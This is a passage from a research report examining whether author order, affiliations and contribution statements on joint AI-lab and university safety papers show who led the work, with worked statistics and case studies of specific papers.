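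Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy are the last authors on the three MATS papers but list no affiliation on any of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the same year, lists both under Google DeepMind on its front page. This report counts the three MATS papers as joint only because of that listing.

It isn't clear why the mentors didn't list DeepMind as their affiliation. They may have mentored the fellows in a personal capacity, in which case leaving it out was accurate. All three teams experimented on models that anyone can download, so they had no obvious need for access to DeepMind's systems. Two of the teams used Google's Gemma 2, but a university group could have used it just as easily.

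Whether these count as joint papers therefore depends on what we want to know. A researcher at a frontier lab supervised the work, and leaving the papers out would hide that. But if we want to know which institutions took part, we should exclude these papers, which make up half of the sample, because DeepMind may have had no role in them.

These omissions also affect larger counts. The 2026 conference survey linked a paper to DeepMind only if the first page or the acknowledgments named the company, so its total of 107 DeepMind papers may leave out some that DeepMind researchers supervised. How many depends on how often lab mentors omit their employer, which we can't estimate from three papers with the same mentor.

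A printed affiliation can also mislead by naming an employer the author joined after doing the work. Sharkey and colleagues list Jeff Wu under Anthropic but note in a footnote that the work predates the job.

### The counts

The first column of numbers below uses only the affiliations listed on each paper. The second adds DeepMind as an affiliation for Nanda and Conmy, and the third moves fellowship papers into their own row.

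| | As printed | With missing employers added | With fellows separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| University first, university last | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University first, lab last | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| University first, no affiliation last | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab first, university last | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab first, lab last | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fellow-led | – | – | 4 |

Once we add the missing employers, each of the six papers has a university author at one end of the list and a lab author at the other. If we treat first authors as leaders, we credit universities with four papers and labs with two. Treating last authors as leaders reverses the result for every paper, which gives universities two and labs four.

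If author order were random, we would expect the first and last authors to come from different sides on only about three of the six papers. Fellowships probably explain much of the excess, since their papers tend to list a fellow first and a mentor last.

Unlike the large counts of AI papers, these papers also let us check whether academics come first more often than their numbers would predict. If author order were random, the probability of a university author coming first would be 1/5 for Lu's paper, 1/4 for Bogdan's, and so on. The six probabilities add up to 2.8, so we would expect about three university first authors by chance. There are four, and random ordering would produce four or more roughly one time in four. The sample therefore gives hardly any evidence that academics come first more often than they would by chance.

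Chance decided the first name on two of the four papers. Bogdan and colleagues flipped a coin to order their two equal first authors. If it had landed the other way, Uzay Macar would have been listed first. Macar lists Aiphabet, which is not a university, so the count of university first authors would have been three instead of four, even though nobody's contribution would have changed. Minder and colleagues also randomised the order of their two first authors, but both are at universities, so the order didn't affect the count.

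Lu's paper could be classified in several ways because Lu lists three affiliations. The rule here treats anyone who lists a university affiliation as a university author, much as Liang and colleagues did for authors with both a university and a company. A program that used only the first affiliation would put Lu under MATS. One that searched for the names of labs would find "Anthropic" in "Anthropic Fellows Program" and would probably record both the first and last authors as lab authors. Oxford is the only university on the paper, so the paper would not have counted as joint if Lu had listed only the two fellowships.

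If we count fellows separately from academics, none of the six papers is academic-led. This is partly because the sample is small and clustered. Nanda is a senior author on three of the six, so those three reflect one mentor's habits more than joint safety papers in general. Counting them as a single case would leave four cases, two led by fellows and two with a lab author first.

### How many papers a percentage would need

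A usable estimate would need a much larger sample. If a share *p* of *n* papers have a university first author, a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 14 papers out of 20, this gives a range of about 48% to 85%, which would not settle whether universities come first on most papers. For 56 out of 80, the share is the same but the range narrows to about 59% to 79%. For four out of six, the range is about 30% to 90%, too wide for a percentage to be worth quoting.

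The formula assumes that the papers are a random sample and independent of one another. These papers are neither, because searches favour papers with the right words in their titles, and papers by the same mentor resemble one another. Even with 20 papers chosen this way, the real uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives.

The conference survey's 107 papers with a DeepMind author would be a better place to start. If three-quarters of them also had a university author, about 80 would be joint papers. Anyone counting them would need to read past the first page, because a reader who stopped there would miss the fellowship in three of the four fellow-led papers here.

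### What the contribution statements add

Four of the six papers include a statement of who did what. In the paper by Minder and colleagues, the roles fit the convention almost perfectly. The two first authors, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, developed all the ideas and experiments, and Nanda, the last author, supervised. A reader who knew only the convention would have correctly inferred who did the work and who supervised, but might have wrongly credited Nanda with the ideas.

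But "all the ideas" must mean the ideas within the project. The method that Minder and Dumas examined came from an earlier paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and colleagues, and Minder and Dumas began by repeating its experiments. So a lab had some influence on the research question, but through published work that anyone could have used, which a contribution statement wouldn't be expected to record.

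It is harder to tell who led Kantamneni and colleagues' paper from its author list. The contribution statement describes Nanda as the "primary senior author", and Max Tegmark and Senthooran Rajamanoharan as advisers. But the front page names MIT as the only institution, and lists two equal first authors at MIT, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, with Tegmark, an MIT professor, second to last. Most readers would take this for an MIT project supervised by Tegmark, with a couple of outside collaborators.

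In this case, the last author position was accurate, but the affiliations were misleading. Following the convention and looking up Nanda's employer would have led to the right answer. A reader who counted institutions instead would have concluded that the paper was academic-led, and would probably have felt quite sure, because no other institution was listed.

*Thought Anchors* states that Nanda and Conmy contributed equally as senior authors and that a coin flip put Conmy last. Yet its contribution statement calls Nanda the "main supervisor" and credits Conmy with proposing one of the paper's methods. These descriptions are compatible if "equal" covers different kinds of senior work, such as one person giving most of the guidance and the other supplying an important idea. Even so, a note about equal contribution can hide a difference in roles. A reader who assumed that the last author was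 the main supervisor would have identified the wrong person but the right employer, since both work at DeepMind.

The main supervisor of each of the three MATS papers was a DeepMind researcher, and two of the papers listed that supervisor last. This is better evidence for the last-author convention than the large biomedical studies provide, because they never recorded supervision. But there is very little of it, and it all comes from teams with the same supervisor.

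Lu and colleagues acknowledge both fellowships and thank someone who mentored the project early on but is not an author. If that person helped choose the direction, the author list would not show it. Lu and Lindsey are both corresponding authors, which makes it a little more likely that Lindsey took an active part rather than being listed last out of courtesy. The other five papers list only the first author or equal first authors for correspondence, which doesn't help identify who supervised.

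### When the author list is two lists

The statement by Phang and colleagues divides the work by institution rather than by person. OpenAI's authors analysed the ChatGPT conversations and built the software that classified them. MIT's authors advised on the survey questions. The two groups jointly designed, ran and analysed the trial. Footnotes list OpenAI's authors as "primary" and MIT's authors as "contributing".

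Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab is the last author. The paper lists all four OpenAI authors first and then all seven MIT authors, ending with Maes. This order explains Maes's position better than the convention that the last author is the supervisor, because the four OpenAI employees were the primary authors and all the MIT authors, including Maes, were contributors.

The two teams also wrote a companion paper, by Fang and colleagues (2025), which describes the trial in full. It has the same eleven authors, but the seven from MIT now come before the four from OpenAI, with the order within each group unchanged. Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT is the first author, Maes is seventh, and Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI is last.

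A count of first and last authors would record OpenAI's paper as lab first and university last, and MIT's as the reverse. The first names would be useful, because each paper lists the side that led it first. The last names would be misleading, because they would suggest that MIT supervised OpenAI's paper and OpenAI supervised MIT's, when each side more likely supervised its own people. The senior author on the leading side appears at the end of the first block, which is Agarwal on OpenAI's paper and Maes on MIT's.

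This inference only works if the authors were deliberately grouped by institution. Four OpenAI authors and seven MIT authors can be arranged by affiliation in 330 ways, and only two of these keep each group together. A random order has a 1 in 165 chance of doing so, so we could be fairly confident that the grouping is deliberate even without the footnotes.

The same check is much weaker for *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al.), which lists two authors from Anthropic followed by two from the University of Toronto. Two of the six possible orders of affiliation keep each institution's authors together, so this would happen by chance a third of the time. David Duvenaud, the last author, may have supervised the study, or he may have been the senior member of a pair of outside contributors listed after the Anthropic authors.

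The four authors' earlier work gives some clues about who contributed what. The study's theme comes partly from a paper that Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, the other Toronto author, helped write. It argued that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and culture. Anthropic provided the conversations and the privacy-preserving tool for analysing them, which Miles McCain had helped develop. The Toronto authors probably influenced the concept, while Anthropic's authors handled the data. This is a guess based on their earlier work and could easily be wrong, since Sharma had also published on a closely related problem, sycophancy.

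If the guess is right, the paper doesn't fit any of the usual types. Lab staff would have carried out the work, as in a staff-led paper, but academics would have supplied much of the thinking and perhaps the supervision. OpenAI's paper with MIT is easier to classify as staff-led, though the trial was a joint effort.

### Private data and first place

Both papers with a lab first author depend on private conversations between users and a company's chatbot, while all four with a university first author use models that outsiders can download. This may be because a company can't give millions of private conversations to a doctoral student at another institution. Its own staff therefore have to do the analysis, and whoever does the analysis is usually listed first.

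With six papers, this pattern could easily be an accident. If two of the six had a lab first author for unrelated reasons, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that they were the two that used private data, since six papers form 15 possible pairs. Topic could also explain the pattern, because the same two papers are the only ones that aren't about interpretability. Perhaps labs lead studies of their users because they care about their products, or perhaps fellowships attract people who want to do interpretability.

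In the companion paper by Fang and colleagues, MIT's authors came first, although the trial used ChatGPT and OpenAI's authors helped to run it. Trial participants agree to take part, so outside researchers can work with their results in ways they can't with ordinary users' conversations. This suggests that author order depends on whether outsiders may handle the data rather than on the use of the company's product. Researchers could test this on a larger sample by recording whether each joint paper's main experiment needed anything that only lab staff could use.

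### Statements from other company papers

Three papers from outside the sample show other ways of dividing the work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at OpenAI in unusual detail. Leo Gao, the first author, set the research direction, led the project, wrote the main software and contributed substantially to the text. Gao also provided technical mentorship to Achyuta Rajaram, the second author. Two other people managed Gao, one after the other.

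Under the convention, a senior author at the end of the list would set the direction and do the mentoring. In this project, the first author did both, along with much of the hands-on work, and the managers had a separate role. If lab researchers often work this way, having a lab employee as first author is stronger evidence that the lab led the project than having a student as first author is evidence that a university did. A student usually has a professor who may have set the direction, while an experienced lab employee may have had no one in that position, or only a manager.

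*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an intern at Meta, doesn't fit the usual account of internships. Kai Zhang, who led the project, started it with Yu Su before the internship began. Zhang designed the methods, built the core software and drafted the manuscript. Zhang's host at Meta, Yifan Wu, provided computing power and logistical support.

Zhang's case shows that a student can bring a project to a company rather than take one the company has chosen. The paper isn't about safety, and Meta is not among the three labs in the sample, but the same could happen at any company that lets interns propose their own work. A reader who saw an internship footnote on such a paper would probably mistakenly credit the company with the idea. Only a contribution statement that included some of the project's history would correct the mistake.

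Some contribution statements are less informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which Google DeepMind funded, lists contributions by initials. DK conceived the project, designed and carried out the experiments, and wrote the paper. VP, ND, PV and SO "advised on the project", and all four had some input into the writing. Because the statement describes the four advisers' roles in the same way, a reader would have to rely on the order of the names to infer who was the main supervisor.

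## What kinds of leadership does author order leave out?

A project's leader can be neither the first nor the last author. Sometimes the team shared a position, negotiated over it or gave it to someone else. In other cases the decisive influence came from an organisation that chose the topic, supplied the model or could have stopped the paper, and author order does not show this.

### Shared first places

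When two people share first authorship, the team still has to list one name first. Since 2020, the American Society for Microbiology has asked authors in its journals to explain how they chose. Mattoon, Miles and colleagues (2024) sorted these explanations in *Analysis of justification for author order and gender bias in author order*. Teams used alphabetical order in 439 cases, seniority in 388 and chance in 130. They gave other reasons in 614 papers, including who had written the manuscript, the length of the authors' first names and the result of a video game. Some teams gave more than one reason.

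These methods would distort a count of joint papers in different ways. A coin toss between a student and a lab employee adds noise to the count without favouring either side. Ramdas objects to alphabetical order partly because many Chinese surnames begin with letters from W to Z, but this would affect the count only if such surnames were more common on one side.

Seniority is more likely to bias the result. Liang and colleagues found that the junior company researchers on joint papers tend to be more experienced than the junior academics, so putting the more senior person first would usually favour the company. Some of the microbiology teams instead put the junior person first to help their career, which would favour the university. The figure of 388 combines both practices.

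Listing equal first authors alphabetically can hide who conceived or led a project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out AI research by itself. The paper has four equal first authors in alphabetical order. According to its contribution statement, Chris Lu and Cong Lu initiated the project and conceived the original ideas, Lange co-initiated it, and Yamada co-led it and contributed core ideas.

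### Two supervisors and one last place

Mongeon, Smith and colleagues argue in *The rise of the middle author* (2017) that treating everyone between the first and last names as a minor contributor is arbitrary, because a paper from several institutions is likely to have more than one supervisor. Biomedical teams often list their minor contributors alphabetically in the middle. To estimate how many authors are wrongly treated as minor contributors, the researchers counted anyone before the alphabetical run as a primary author and anyone after it as a supervisor.

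Five consecutive names would appear in alphabetical order by chance in about 4.3% of randomly ordered ten-author lists. Mongeon and colleagues therefore used only the 74,555 articles with a single alphabetical run that was at least 95% likely to be deliberate. On average, they classified 21% of an article's authors as primary, 60% as middle and 19% as supervisors, which would give a ten-author paper about two supervisors. But they inferred these roles from position alone, and teams that alphabetise their middle authors may not be typical.

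In AI, for example, the contribution statement in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lu and colleagues, 2025) marks Jeff Clune and David Ha as "equal advising" and describes their guidance in identical words. Clune was a professor at the University of British Columbia and Ha ran the company Sakana AI, so a count of last authors would credit their joint supervision to only the university or only the company.

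In the microbiology data, 2,237 papers had equal contributors at the front of the author list and only 398 had them at the end. Supervisors may share their role less often, or they may care less about a footnote marking equal contribution.

In some papers, alphabetical order determines who is listed last. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report on the dangers of AI systems interacting, divides its authors into groups, from the lead author to the advisers, and lists each group alphabetically. The last author is therefore the adviser whose name comes latest in the alphabet. Hammond, the first author, led, organised and edited the whole report.

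### Bargaining over the order

Author order can be a poor record of contributions because authors disagree about who did the most. *A Platform (Authorships.org) for the Objective Qualification and Order of Academic Authorship* describes six collaborators on a clinical study who each proposed an order for their paper. All six agreed that everyone deserved to be an author, but they agreed on the order no more than chance would predict. They blamed this partly on misconceptions about how much work their colleagues had done. This was only one team, but *Authorship ethics* (2021), a review of earlier research, cites a survey in which 38% of respondents reported disputes over author order.

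Junior researchers are in a weak position when coauthors disagree over credit. Savchenko and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Authorship Conflicts in Academia*, surveyed 752 academics and found that these conflicts begin as early as the master's degree and doctorate. At the US National Institutes of Health, coauthors first try to settle a dispute informally, and the senior or corresponding author has the final say at that stage. Partin and Hosseini (2025), in *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, acknowledge that junior coauthors may lack the confidence to argue their case or may not be part of the discussion.

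People who leave a project early can also lose credit. Partin and Hosseini give the example of someone who helps conceive a project and design the experiments, then leaves before others collect the data and write the first draft. The people who stayed would probably get the better author position. An intern could lose first authorship this way if the lab continued the project after the internship, and so could a student who graduated before their research group finished the work.

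Career need has the opposite effect. If a supervisor follows Ramdas's rule and puts the student first, the university gets first place more often than contributions alone would justify. The effect of bargaining on the count therefore depends on whether the powerful person on the team wants the credit or wants to give it away.

### Last authors who did little

In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, Nurmohamed, Voigt and colleagues (2021) asked 479 corresponding authors how they had chosen the last author. In 61.4% of cases, the last author had provided the concept, supervision and overall responsibility. In 3.8%, the last author was the most senior member of the group and had not contributed to the study. The remaining third fit neither description, and may include people who supervised the study but didn't supply the concept.

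This is unusually direct evidence about last authors, and it suggests that few of them contribute nothing. The true figure may be higher than 3.8%, because only about a third of those invited replied and some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules. In 12.7% of cases, the department automatically put a senior member on every paper. The percentages may also not apply to machine learning, which has different customs from orthopaedics.

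Contribution statements can also be used to look for authors who did little. *Beyond Authorship* (Maddi and Teixeira da Silva, 2024) examined 81,823 articles in *PLOS ONE* and found that about 9% had at least one author whose only roles were supervision, administration, funding or resources. It classifies this as potentially inappropriate authorship because these roles don't involve a direct intellectual contribution to the paper.

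The last position should reveal who supervised a paper, so an author who only supervised doesn't mislead someone trying to find out who led it. Authors who supplied only money or materials are more misleading, but they made up less than 1% of the 546,880 authors. Company affiliations were 54% more common among them than in the journal as a whole, so a company author is somewhat more likely than others to be on a paper only for providing resources.

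### Agenda, access, money and permission to publish

People can shape a paper by setting the research agenda before the paper has any authors. Google fits its student projects to company priorities, and mentors at Anthropic pitch projects to fellows. Whoever decides which problems to offer may never meet the student or fellow who picks one, and may not be listed as an author.

People who give researchers access can also matter a great deal to a paper without becoming authors. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its AI was not capable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). In the acknowledgments, they thank DeepMind for publishing the argument and Mary Phuong for clarifying its main claim before the project started, but the contribution statement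 mentions neither.

Leaving DeepMind off the author list was reasonable, since Barrett supervised the review and DeepMind had only made it possible. If the reviewers had needed an unreleased model, DeepMind could have had much more influence over the result by setting conditions on what they tested, and the author list could still have been the same.

Author order also leaves out funding, so it doesn't show whether a professor listed last has a company grant. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such a tie doesn't show that the company chose the topic.

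A company can also decide not to publish, which leaves no author list to examine. Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons AI companies might keep safety research to themselves. Competitors could use it to improve their own models, and attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard. Staff may also not want to write a paper.

Even a perfect count of who led published papers could understate how often labs lead, if companies hold back more of the projects their own staff led. Suppose lab staff lead 50 joint projects and academics lead another 50. Companies hold back 20 of the projects their own staff led but only 5 of the others, because academics need publications and push for them. Labs would then have led 30 of the 75 published papers, or 40%, despite having led half of the projects.

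Sometimes a company objects to a paper that has outside coauthors. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru left the company in the dispute that followed. The other authors included academics at the University of Washington, so removing the Google names would have made a joint paper look purely academic.

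### Following ideas instead of authors

Giziński and colleagues object to classifying papers as academic or corporate by the first author's affiliation, because this overlooks what a company contributes when its researcher is further down the list. They also reject the opposite rule, which counts a paper as corporate if any author works for a company. They put papers co-written by academics and researchers at large technology companies ("Big Tech") in a separate, mixed group and measure how well each group's ideas spread.

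Their method treats phrases in abstracts as "memes", in the original sense of ideas that people copy from one another. A phrase scores highly if papers tend to use it when they cite an earlier paper that used it, and seldom use it otherwise. The score combines three numbers:

- **Frequency** is the share of all papers that contain the phrase.
- **The sticking factor** covers papers that cite an earlier paper containing the phrase. It is the share of them that repeat it.
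- **The sparking factor** covers papers that cite no such paper. It is the share of them that use the phrase anyway.

The meme score is a phrase's frequency multiplied by its sticking factor and divided by its sparking factor. In Giziński and colleagues' example, three of six papers contain a phrase, so its frequency is 1/2. Three of the six cite an earlier paper that contains the phrase, and one of those three repeats it, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Two of the three that don't cite such a paper also use the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. The score is 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 1/4.

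To compare groups, they recalculated the sticking factor using only citations to one group's papers at a time. A high result for Big Tech would mean that researchers who cite its papers often pick up phrases from them.

They applied this to 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. Almost 98% were purely academic and about 0.5% were purely Big Tech. Within the dataset, 54% of the mixed papers had no citations, compared with 61% of the purely Big Tech papers and 65% of the purely academic ones.

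Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and Big Tech in how readily ideas spread when they compared all phrases. Because the groups write about different things, the researchers also compared the same phrases across groups. In that comparison, phrases spread most readily from Big Tech papers and least readily from academic ones.

They conclude that the usual picture of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple. But the matched comparison seems fairer than the other one, and it supports that picture more than their conclusion suggests. The matched comparison doesn't show why the phrases spread. Big Tech's papers may have had better ideas, or researchers may pay more attention to a paper from Google.

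The method puts all joint papers in one mixed group, which avoids guessing who led them. A professor's project with one Google coauthor therefore goes in the same group as a Google project with one academic coauthor. Separating them would require going back to author order or finding a better record. The method also relies on stated affiliations, so an intern who gives only a university still counts as an academic.

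About a fifth of the study's top memes were unrelated or meaningless phrases, such as "paper" and "results". The data stop in 2020, and Giziński and colleagues note that standard databases leave out publications from organisations such as Anthropic. So the study is useful evidence about whose ideas spread in AI, but it provides very little evidence about who leads joint safety papers.

### Should papers have to say who did what?

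A contribution statement would settle many of the cases above. Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers in data visualisation and human–computer interaction to list each coauthor's roles on a recent paper, first in their own words and then using CRediT's 14 standard roles. They also asked what the researchers thought of such statements.

People with less power were the most enthusiastic about contribution statements. One doctoral student wanted them to be mandatory, because factors other than contributions can affect author order. Another participant had written down their own contributions to argue for first authorship. Some valued the process of writing the statements, since it can get a team to discuss credit openly.

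Others thought statements were a chore or doubted that they solved anything. An adviser who has the final say over author order can have it over the statement too, and students may feel pressure to credit a supervisor with extra roles. By the end of a project, people also forget who did what. One participant worried that readers would count roles, which would make someone whose only role was "conceptual" look unimportant.

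The last worry matches experience at the NIH. Partin and Hosseini find CRediT useful in disputes because it gives both sides the same vocabulary, but it doesn't rank the roles, and people interpret "supervision" in different ways. The NIH therefore also asks who collected, analysed and interpreted the data for each figure. That gives a much clearer record of the hands-on work, but few teams would do this without a dispute.

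Solen and colleagues recommend that publishers encourage contribution statements without requiring them, offer flexible templates, and exempt the statements from page limits, as NeurIPS did for impact statements in 2020. Their study can't show how popular this would be, because they recruited mainly through McNutt's recent collaborators and one person who objected to such statements declined to take part.

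Teams that disagree about credit are probably the least likely to write a voluntary statement, so anyone counting papers by their statements would tend to miss the hardest cases. This is a good argument for requiring statements on joint papers, where an intern or fellow may depend on the lab for a future job. But a requirement would also lead more authors to write statements under pressure.

Contribution statements are feasible in machine learning. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists the roles of eleven authors in a single grid. But a grid normally covers only the people on the author list, which can itself be incomplete. Two contributors to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) joined between ICML's abstract and full-paper deadlines and couldn't be authors on the conference submission, so the team added them to the arXiv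 version.

Even a complete CRediT grid would not show who set the agenda or whether a company had to approve the paper. For a joint safety paper, several of CRediT's 14 roles would be less useful than a few sentences on where the project began, who supplied the models and who could have blocked publication.

### When author order is good enough

Unlike contribution statements, author order is available for every paper and takes almost no effort to collect. Contribution statements are mostly free text, often with initials in place of names, and *NaïveRole* (2019) describes how hard this makes them to analyse in bulk. Author order also works reasonably well on average. Corrêa and colleagues found that first and last authors made the most kinds of contribution.

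An average over many papers can be accurate even if author order misidentifies who led many of them, as long as the errors cancel out. Suppose that academics led 60 of 100 joint papers and labs led the other 40. If author order wrongly assigns six of the academics' papers to labs and six of the labs' papers to universities, the academic count is still 60. Equal error rates would not cancel out in this case. If 10% of each group were misassigned, six papers would move to labs and four to universities, and the academic count would be 58.

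When a coin toss decides author order, the resulting errors roughly cancel, but errors from listed affiliations probably favor universities. Interns who list only a university make lab-supervised papers look academic-led. Graduates who list a new employer make university projects look staff-led, but there are probably fewer of them.

Suppose that universities and labs each supervised 50 of 100 joint papers. Interns who listed only a university first-authored 15 of the labs' papers, and graduates who had moved to a lab first-authored 3 of the universities'. Counting by first author would then credit universities with 62 papers. With 1,000 papers and the same proportions, it would credit them with 620, so a larger sample would make the wrong answer look more certain. These errors affect estimates of who supervised the papers, but not of who did the hands-on work.

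This bias has probably grown with the labs' new fellowships, which would make comparisons between years unfair. A rise in university first authors since 2025 could reflect those fellowships rather than more leadership by professors.

One way to deal with this is to repeat the count under different assumptions. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, divides credit in two ways, first assuming that the order of middle authors reflects how much they did, then assuming that it doesn't. Both versions give the last author the second-largest share, so the study doesn't test that assumption.

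The most useful check for joint safety papers would be to count known interns and fellows twice, first as academics and then as lab-supervised researchers. If universities led most papers in both counts, it wouldn't matter much which was right. If the answer changed between counts, researchers would have to find out who supervised the interns and fellows before concluding whether universities or labs lead these papers.
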